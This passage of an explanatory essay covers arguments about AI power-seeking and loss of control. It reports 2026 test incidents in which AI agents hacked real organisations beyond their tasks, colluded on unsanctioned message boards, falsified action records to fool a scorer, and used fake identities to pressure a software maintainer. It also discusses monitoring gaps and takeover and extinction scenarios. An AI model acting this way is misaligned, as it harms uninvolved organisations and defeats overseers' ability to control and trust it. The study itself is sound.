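3. Whatever its aims are, it will usually achieve them better if it survives, has more resources and stays free from correction.
4. A capable enough system could act on this and succeed against human opposition.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out an early version of step 3 in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Bostrom developed step 1 into the "orthogonality thesis" and step 3 into the "instrumental convergence thesis" in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up step 3 as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" in *Human Compatible* (2019).

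### Aims and means

According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the example of a program that tries to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but it would not start trying to win or to reduce poverty, even if it learned exactly what people mean by "good".

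The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't show that strange aims are likely. Gallow remarks in *Instrumental Divergence* that it is fair to think a system trained for a task will probably want to do that task, rather than one of the countless other things it could want.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that many different goals would give an AI reason to pursue the same means. Suppose a system's only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It could calculate more digits if it had more computers, and it would calculate fewer if someone switched it off or gave it a different goal. It would therefore have a reason to acquire computers and prevent interference, even if it had no feelings about people. Bostrom lists five such means: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by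 default?*, points out that many, if not all, of these are forms of power.

Step 4 often starts from a comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on people, supposedly because people are more intelligent. By this reasoning, people should be wary of building something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith calls the comparison suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, while people can control much of how they train an AI.

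He puts more weight on how AI differs from an accident such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread. An AI that wanted to keep its power would work against the people trying to contain it, and might plan better than they do.

### How training could instil the wrong aims

Developers create a modern AI system by searching for one that scores well on some measure of behaviour, rather than by writing its aims into it directly. The aims behind that behaviour may not be the ones the developers intended. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews two ways this happens.

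One reason people might lose control of a very capable AI is that they give it the wrong measure of what they want. Researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Russell imagines the same mistake on a larger scale, where people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible and it gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs at once.

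Even when the measure is fine, a system can also learn an aim that matches it only in training. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but it also learned to collect keys as a goal in itself. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Developers could correct such aims if they could see them, but the inner workings of AI systems are still hard to interpret. A system with the aim of disempowering people would also have a good reason not to reveal it.

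Thorstad accepts that training will go somewhat wrong but doubts that it will go wrong enough to cause a catastrophe. He argues that the examples of training going wrong involve very simple systems, and that language models understand what people want much better. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was superintelligent and aimed only to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he suggested infecting everyone with tumours, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

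Thorstad is right that a modern system is unlikely to misunderstand the request in the way Russell describes. But GPT-4o's answer shows only that it could identify what people would approve of, and a system can do that without acting on it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though they could presumably have explained why that was wrong. A system with bad aims and some skill at hiding them would also have given Thorstad the same answer.

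### A robot with an off switch

Several researchers have tried to prove step 3 mathematically. The best-known results are from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019). They model an agent that moves between a fixed number of states and collects a reward in each, and ask which course of action is best under many different ways of assigning the rewards.

In a simplified case, a robot can either shut itself down permanently or stay on and settle in room A, B or C. Suppose we know nothing about its preferences and assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four endings at random. Shutdown has a one in four chance of getting the highest value, so the robot does better to stay on three times in four. With 99 rooms, it would do better to stay on 99 times in 100.

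If an assignment of values makes shutdown the best ending, swapping the values of shutdown and room A makes staying on best. Every assignment that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on, so shutdown cannot be best in a majority of assignments. Turner and colleagues prove this for a wide class of environments, but their general result guarantees only that staying on is best in at least as many assignments as shutdown. The three-to-one ratio comes from the particular numbers in this example.

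They define the power of a state as the average, over possible reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*. *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s*, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the robot can get only one reward there and its average is 1/2. The state from which the robot can choose among three rooms has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random numbers.

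The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends on one final screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of situations. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour staying alive, although most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring.

The theorems cover only agents that act optimally in a finite model, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real trained systems rarely do. The theorems are about keeping options open, but the claim that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others.

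### Trained aims are not random draws

The robot stays on three times in four only because we assigned its preferences at random. Developers don't do that, so Thorstad thinks the theorems have little bearing on real systems. He asks us to imagine a man who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of swaps that would make him a criminal, but has almost no effect on how likely he is to be one.

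Thorstad also shows that counting states can give absurd results. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and there are still three rooms, the robot in our example will prefer Dreamland three times in four. Either developers can make most AI systems safe by offering them Dreamland, or we can learn little from the number of states about what an intelligent agent would choose. The second seems far more plausible, and it undermines the original result too.

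Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They write that people who know nothing else about a reward function should expect it to encourage power-seeking, but that designers usually try to specify a good one. They reply that a reward function without bad incentives may still be hard to find.

Tarsney describes a better role for the random draw, which is to identify a default that training has to overcome. The danger then comes from people being unable to check that training has overcome it before they first use a system. This seems right, but it makes the argument depend mostly on step 2 rather than on the theorems. Tarsney says it is unclear whether reliably removing such tendencies will be hard.

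#### Gallow's test

Gallow grants that the AI's desires are a random draw and asks whether catastrophe would follow even then. He proves that, in a single decision between two acts with different expected consequences, random desires are just as likely to favour one act as the other. The robot example shows why this is compatible with Turner and colleagues' result. If the robot had to accept a room picked by lottery, staying on would be better only half the time. Staying on is better three times in four because the robot can choose the room later.

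Gallow finds that an agent with randomly chosen desires is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its present desires, and acts that give it more choices later. He does not list biases toward survival, gaining resources or better thinking. A system that made itself more intelligent might even leave more to chance, because it couldn't predict what it would then decide. He concludes that these three biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

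#### How much power is enough?

Both critics also distinguish what would be useful to an agent from what it will pursue. Gallow says that a billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire because of the time it would take. Thorstad could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument that AI will cause catastrophe therefore has to show that AI would want not just some power but enough to disempower humanity permanently, and that it would accept that result. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without destroying every competitor.

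How much this helps a system depends on its aim. In Gallow's example, a system whose only aim is to bring you milk as soon as possible would waste time by taking over the world first. A system that aims to compute as many digits of pi as possible could always use more computers. An aim with no upper limit, in a system that gives little weight to anything else, is much more dangerous than a task with an end. None of these proofs can show whether training produces such unlimited aims, because that is a question about actual systems.

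Tarsney defends part of the original thesis. He accepts that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. But the thesis is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If one option let the agent bring about any outcome it liked, no other option could serve it better, whatever its goals. The thesis is therefore less predictive for today's systems than for the very capable ones the argument is about. So good behaviour by a weak system is limited evidence of how a strong one would behave, because the weak system may never have had an opportunity to gain power that was worth taking.

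### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith breaks the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the premises before it are true. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some powerful skill, such as scientific research or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people. All six premises are about what happens by 2070, a date he chose so that many of his readers could expect to see whether he was right.

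| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
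| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% estimates lower the total most. On the third premise, Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, but a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and developers can also limit its abilities and monitor it. He expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems unless the system is actively deceiving people. On the fifth, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the end of human power. People would have strong reasons to act before the damage went that far.

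In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Higher confidence in the early premises could account for part of such a rise, since treating the first two as certain and leaving the others unchanged gives about 10%.

#### The trouble with multiplying guesses

Critics of this method, including the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, argue that a long chain of premises tends to make the final probability too low, because people are reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability. Someone who gives every premise 80% gets 26% from six premises but 7% from twelve, even if the twelve divide the same argument more finely.

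People also struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. In a world where AI systems have already seized enough power to do a trillion dollars of damage, both the systems and the world's response to them would probably be worse than we now expect. The conclusion could also be true even if some of the premises are false. For example, someone could build a dangerous system out of curiosity rather than because of strong incentives.

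Carlsmith takes these criticisms seriously. He treats the product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises. He also tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, though he admits he was already used to thinking in terms of six. But using fewer premises can hide how many things have to go wrong.

The other sources of error are larger. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. Most of the people he discusses the risk with already worry about it, and he suspects this biases him in ways he can't fully correct. The figure is best read as one informed person's view that the risk is far from negligible. The breakdown is more useful than the total because it lets people see which premises they disagree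 about.

Surveys of experts provide limited evidence. Thorstad cites four, published between 2016 and 2022, in which many researchers expressed sympathy for claims about existential risk. All four predate the AI agents that companies use now. Most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe risks, but that ranking doesn't measure how likely they thought the harm was. The fifth premise is also mostly about how governments and companies would respond, and expertise in building AI doesn't make someone an expert on that.

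### Why speed makes control harder

Carlsmith's argument does not require an intelligence explosion. If AI improves gradually, he expects failures of increasing severity, such as systems that steal money or seize infrastructure, and he thinks people may well contain and learn from them. People have held back other technologies before. Some countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and people have largely avoided human cloning.

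People could lose control of AI even if it improves gradually. Safety measures may make a system more expensive or less capable, which puts careful developers at a disadvantage against reckless ones. A system with long-term aims might also behave well for years after its release, then stop when behaving badly would serve those aims better.

Faster AI progress makes each of these problems worse. Suppose an official inquiry into a serious AI failure takes a year. At today's pace, the newest systems would be one year more advanced than the one that failed by the time the inquiry ended. If progress were ten times as fast, they would be the equivalent of ten years more advanced, and the findings might be useless. At that faster pace, a developer six months ahead of its rivals would have the equivalent of a five-year lead, and so would any misaligned system it had built.

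People would also understand less of what was happening. Chan and colleagues warn that as AI takes over AI research, people will lose opportunities to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. A researcher who no longer designs training runs will find it harder to tell when something is wrong with one. Companies could use AI to supervise AI, but nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. Chan and colleagues also say that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee.

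The third problem is that flawed systems might pass on their flaws to their successors. An AI that does most of a company's research could write the training data for the next model, design the tests and interpret the results. If it had unintended aims, it could pass them on, a possibility that Ord also raises. Gallow's results give this worry some support. He finds that random desires favour only one of the means on Bostrom's list, which is keeping one's present desires. But a misaligned AI would face the same difficulty as its developers, because it too would have to instil particular aims in a system it might not fully understand. A flaw could also spread unintentionally, for example if a system that cannot recognise a certain kind of error trains a successor that cannot recognise it either.

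Chan and colleagues point out that AI could also help by speeding up safety research, and that it might far surpass people in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it does so in general, which would leave more time to prepare. But automated safety research is only useful if people can tell good work from bad, because otherwise they will have to trust the systems they are trying to check.

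### Resisting control and handing it over

In the scenarios above, an AI keeps or takes power against people's wishes, but people could also give power away. A company might let AI make its investment decisions because AI makes them better, and then find that no one on its staff understands the business well enough to overrule it. The AI might never have resisted anything, in which case the four steps at the start of this argument would not apply. If many companies and governments did the same, people could slowly lose their influence.

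The two routes to losing control, AI taking power and people handing it over, call for different precautions. Developers can test whether a system resists shutdown, but those tests won't show whether people would still dare to shut it down. The routes can also overlap, because the easiest way for a power-seeking system to gain power might be to make itself useful and wait for people to offer it.

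Carlsmith wants to avoid a transfer of power to AI that nobody chose, or that people accepted before they understood what they were giving up. He doesn't assume that people should always keep power over AI. Some future systems might have moral claims of their own, and sharing power with them might eventually be right.

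## What tests and incidents show about control

Between April and July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked or tried to deceive people and organisations that were not involved in the tests. Earlier arguments about losing control of AI relied mostly on theory and small experiments, so these cases are some of the best evidence so far. All of them happened during tests of hacking skill, in which testers switch off some safeguards to find out what a model can do. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, though they are better evidence of what agents can do.

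The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and investigators inferred the agents' motives from that text. Any claim about what an agent wanted or believed depends on what it wrote.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code as proof. Two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model and about 5% to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off Sol's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

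The benchmark's developers estimated that 30% to 40% of the programs were impossible to break into through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some discovered that they could leave messages on a shared internal system. Roughly 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

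Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct code for any task. They did not rely on this method because they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. So they started looking for ways to fool the scorer. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

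The agents were wrong about the scorer. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI did not check the records, so the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the codes. Their motive therefore looks almost trivial, which is reassuring about their aims, but that small aim and a mistake were enough to lead to a days-long attack on another company.

The agents also had other reasons for joining. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in task solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 in gaining credentials or infrastructure for wider use, and 21 in helping the group. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

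Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. "However task impossible, peers doing it," one wrote before continuing. A few showed restraint, including one that refused to join and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulation of a real person. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing took part. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

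The agents got into private database records and code repositories at Hugging Face. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, as OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The attack weakened on 12 July, when many agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

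### Real targets in other tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six runs, across three incidents, in which its model Claude had broken into real organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In each, Claude was asked to find a piece of secret information on a fictional network. It was told it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the connection open. Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring it uses for released models, although the models still had their safety training.

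In the most serious incident, Claude took credentials from a real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In the second, it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into its infrastructure. In the third, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Claude was trying to complete the exercise, and for much of the time it treated the real systems as part of a simulation. The three models involved reacted differently to signs that the systems were real:

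- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, but did not stop on that account.
- Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then talked itself back into believing in the simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026.
- A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though only after breaking in.

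Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but that it would need more tests to be confident. The caution is justified because the encouraging result comes from a single run.

AISI gave its agents internet access to find out what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. It also had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models, and the investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

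In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

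These agents were also trying to solve their task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led them to believe that no legitimate solution existed, which probably encouraged them to look elsewhere. The faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because agents in other runs behaved this way with the instructions they needed.

AISI's rate of one run in 12 is not comparable with Anthropic's rate of about one in 23,500. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, in tests that it had mostly meant to seal off from the internet, while AISI also counted attempts and had left the internet open. Neither figure shows how often an agent with normal safeguards would do the same.

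### How well monitoring worked

OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the internal system that carried their messages. OpenAI's security staff began investigating on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use caused an outage. The company switched to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the old messages, and restarted its tests on 7 July. Agents were communicating again within a day. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

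Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, but the company did not find it until late July. Anthropic reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. AISI reacted fastest, stopping every run within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general network monitoring because there was no live monitoring of the test itself.

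Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims only that the company's production guardrails would have detected it. Both claims are plausible, because much of the behaviour was blatant. But both companies have an interest in making them, and OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from their investigation.

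OpenAI also plans to monitor its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out while working. The July transcripts give this plan some support. In about 7% of them, agents successfully falsified some record of their actions, apparently as small tests of ways to fool the scorer. The recorded actions alone would have misled a reader in places. The agents' reasoning was much more candid, and Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the agents tried to disguise it.

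Models may not keep revealing this much in their reasoning. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were being logged, so it may have written them freely because it did not expect anyone to read them. If models learn to leave out incriminating reasoning, this kind of monitoring will catch less.

The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to rely on AI to read them. Many ran to millions of tokens, or the length of dozens of novels. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They did not see it lie, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. An early automated search for deception also missed the falsified records, which the investigators discovered only on their third visit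 to OpenAI.

### Engineering failures or early warnings?

Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools.) *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the advisory firm IANS, takes a similar view of OpenAI's case and stresses the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). If this reading is right, most of the remedies are familiar, such as checking network settings, watching the logs and making sure that tasks have solutions.

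One investigator of the OpenAI breach, writing in Planned Obsolescence (2026), called it "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one. AISI thinks the kind of risk has changed, because capable agents inside a laboratory may now cause harm without anyone misusing them. CyberScoop (2026) reported that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

The engineering explanation accounts for how the agents reached real targets, and better engineering would probably have prevented most of the damage. But it does not explain why agents carried on when they knew they were out of bounds. It fits Anthropic's incidents best, since Claude was working from false information, although Opus 4.7 continued after it recognised the mistake. It fits OpenAI's case much less well, because those agents wrote that nobody had authorised them to attack Hugging Face. Stronger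 barriers will also help less outside tests, where many agents need internet access to be useful.

The security writer Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" (*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, 2026), after the folk-tale genie who grants a wish literally and ignores what the person obviously meant. OpenAI's agents arguably behaved worse, because their instructions explicitly ruled out the methods they used.

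However, none of the investigators found an agent with a lasting aim hostile to people. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and they focused less on Hugging Face when they found little there about the scorer. They also did not show that they could survive a determined human response. When their stolen access stopped working, some waited, and one concluded that the service was probably overloaded. Anthropic saw no attempt by Claude to copy itself elsewhere, and AISI's agents did not try to break out of their test environment.

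This is limited reassurance, since the agents mostly did not know that people were trying to stop them. Their work also outlasted them. The agent that started OpenAI's message board passed its notes to another with a much larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others. Some agents agreed to experiments likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the group. At AISI, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. These agents gave up their own runs fairly readily, so a test of whether each one resisted shutdown could have missed the problem. Theories of power-seeking usually emphasise a system's efforts to preserve itself.

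Knowing what caused the behaviour would help in fixing it. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI did not cover either question. One researcher told them that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from strangers. If that is the main cause, changing the training could fix much of the problem. If the cause is training agents to persist at difficult tasks, the problem will be harder to fix, because persistence also makes them useful.

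### Baum's checklist, two years later

Before these incidents, Seth Baum, who with Owe had brought runaway AI into the debate on sustainability, examined whether language models could take over the world. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, took seven characteristics from earlier theoretical work. Six are abilities that might make a takeover possible, and the seventh is having dangerous goals. He expressed the risk as

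*R* = *P*<sub>T</sub> × *P*<sub>K</sub>

where *P*<sub>T</sub> is the probability that a system could take over, and *P*<sub>K</sub> is the probability that a catastrophic takeover would follow if it could.

He judged *P*<sub>T</sub> to be low, perhaps very low, for the models of the time. Their most important weakness was planning. When researchers asked GPT-4 for a sentence that would still make sense with its words reversed, it suggested "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we".

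| Characteristic | Baum's assessment in 2024 | Evidence by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing its own intelligence | Limited to narrow areas, with people doing the leading research | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, under supervision |
| Strategy | Poor even at basic planning | Agents ran projects for days and divided the work among hundreds, but made serious misjudgements |
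| Social manipulation | Some ability to deceive, seen in games and anecdotes | An agent used fake identities to press a real person, without success |
| Hacking | A tool for human hackers | Agents broke into real organisations on their own |
| Technology research | A tool for human scientists | Agents did all the engineering for two research papers but showed poor judgement |
| Economic productivity | Promising, but unreliable and with a doubtful business model | Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, but people still ran the company |
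| Dangerous goals | Uncertain | Agents broke rules to complete tasks, with no sign of wanting to take over |

Hacking has changed the most. Baum thought that models needed further abilities before they could carry out hacking operations on their own, but the agents of 2026 carried them out against targets no one had asked them to attack.

Progress in strategy is harder to judge because Baum used the term to mean the ability to pursue distant goals against intelligent opposition, and the agents met little opposition until people noticed them. They could organise a large project, but they based much of it on a false assumption about the scorer. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

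Baum did not claim that a system with all seven characteristics would succeed in taking over, or that a system would need all seven to do so. He doubted that current AI methods would ever produce the missing abilities, but he advised those who govern AI to watch for them and to consider more aggressive measures if they appeared. Autonomous hacking has now appeared, and several of the others have partly appeared, so his condition has been partly met.

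## How loss of control could do permanent damage

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were outside their developer's control for several days, but the companies shut them out and carried on. Losing control of an AI is therefore not a catastrophe in itself. To threaten long-term sustainability, the harm would have to reach most of the world and be impossible to undo. This is the fourth premise of the argument about runaway AI.

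*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the route to permanent disaster into stages. A dangerous process has to affect the real world, spread widely, defeat attempts to stop it and grow into a catastrophe for civilisation as a whole. Attempts to preserve or rebuild what matters must then fail. Each stage needs its own argument, because evidence for one is not evidence for the next. The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that AI agents can do unauthorised damage, but they provide almost no evidence about whether people could recover from something much larger.

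### Four paths for civilisation

Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, describe four broad courses that the distant future could take:

- On a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays roughly as it is now.
- On a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events do it great harm.
- On a technological transformation trajectory, radical new technology puts it on a fundamentally different course.
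- On an astronomical trajectory, it expands beyond Earth.

According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which Baum directs, the paper's main point is that present actions may affect civilisation's course for millions, billions or even trillions of years.

Loss of control could lead to any of the four. An AI in charge might preserve society much as it found it, perhaps because its developers had trained it to avoid disruption. It might instead kill everyone, rebuild the economy around its own needs, or settle other planets without taking any people. Preserving society indefinitely would also end badly, because Earth won't stay habitable forever and a society that never changed would never leave.

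The trajectories can also follow one another, so a catastrophe does not necessarily determine the distant future. *Baum on the Long-Term Future of Human Civilisation*, a podcast interview, covers how survivors might restore civilisation after a collapse and whether people should be working on this now.

### Why recovery might fail

In a 2019 BBC essay, *Why catastrophes can change the course of humanity*, Baum considers a nuclear war involving every country that has nuclear weapons. Such a war would be much worse than the likelier one between Russia and the United States, but much of the world, including most of Africa and Latin America, would presumably still escape immediate destruction. GCRI's *Adaptation to and Recovery from Global Catastrophe* raises the possibility that survivors of a nuclear war or pandemic could adapt, rebuild civilisation and perhaps settle space.

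Open Philanthropy, which funds work on global risks, describes a stronger view that humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction, with its long-term prospects almost unchanged. Open Philanthropy's own work also covers lesser catastrophes. Nobody has ever had to rebuild an industrial civilisation, so it seems too early to be confident either way.

After a war or a pandemic, the original danger usually fades. The bombs have already exploded, and a virus that kills its hosts runs out of people to infect. Survivors still face hunger, cold and lost knowledge, but these don't adapt to what people do. A runaway AI could remain active, detect that people were rebuilding, and stop them if it considered them a threat. Chan and colleagues describe a possible early form of this danger, in which more capable systems run outside their operators' infrastructure as persistent networks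 that are hard to contain.

Permanence is still a demanding standard. Suppose that people living under an AI had a 1% chance of regaining control in each decade. They would have about a 37% chance of still being without control after a thousand years, but only about a 0.004% chance after ten thousand. A takeover that leaves people a steady chance of reversing it is therefore temporary on the scale of a million years. It is permanent only if that chance keeps shrinking towards zero.

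If an AI took control, people's chance of regaining it might well shrink over time. The AI could improve and copy itself, while people lost the skills they would need to run things without it. Hardware wears out, though, an AI's aims might change as it builds successors, and several AIs might fight one another. Any of these could end one system's rule without putting people back in charge.

### The case for extinction

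Extinction is the one outcome certain to be permanent for humanity. Yudkowsky and his fellow AI researcher Nate Soares believe it will almost certainly follow if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they start from the familiar worry that training will instil unintended aims, and argue that few such aims would be best served by keeping people alive. People use energy and materials that the AI could use for something else, and they might build a rival to it. Even if the AI ignored people, its industry could kill them as a side effect, much as people have wiped out other species without disliking them.

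Yudkowsky and Soares think people can predict that the AI would win without knowing how, just as someone who plays chess against the program Stockfish can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the institute that Soares leads, concludes that the default course of AI development is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction. It urges the United States to develop the ability to halt dangerous AI activities.

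The chess comparison is a good answer to people who demand a detailed plan before they will take the risk seriously. But Stockfish starts with the same pieces as its opponent, while a runaway AI would start with few factories, weapons or laboratories under its control. Even the best chess program would lose if it had only its king. The main question is how far intelligence can make up for a lack of material power. Companies and governments may also weaken this objection by giving AI systems control of more and more of these resources.

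The claim about aims is also weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Gallow and Thorstad argue that a system can benefit from more power without wanting all of it, and that an AI with even a slight concern for people might spare them. Humanity uses only about 1/6,000 as much energy as Earth absorbs from sunlight, so the AI might give up very little by sparing people. That helps only if the AI has some concern for them.

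### RAND's attempt to find a way

In a 2025 study, a team at RAND, an American research organisation, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread. The researchers asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of society as extinction. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

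They examined three threats:

- **Nuclear war** would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.
- **Pandemics** are a plausible route to extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, when a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.
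- **Climate change** from carbon dioxide would leave people somewhere to live, perhaps near the poles. Some industrial gases trap far more heat and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people produce each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

The team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt it as an objective, gain control of the key physical systems, persuade people to help it while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep operating after human society had collapsed. Vermeer considers this immensely difficult but not impossible, and says someone could build such an AI unintentionally.

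The study is valuable because it replaces a vague fear with quantities that people can check. But its results give only limited support to the original hypothesis, since two of the three threats remained possible routes to extinction. The results also suggest precautions that are useful whatever one thinks of AI, such as restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching for new diseases.

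#### Control first, extinction later

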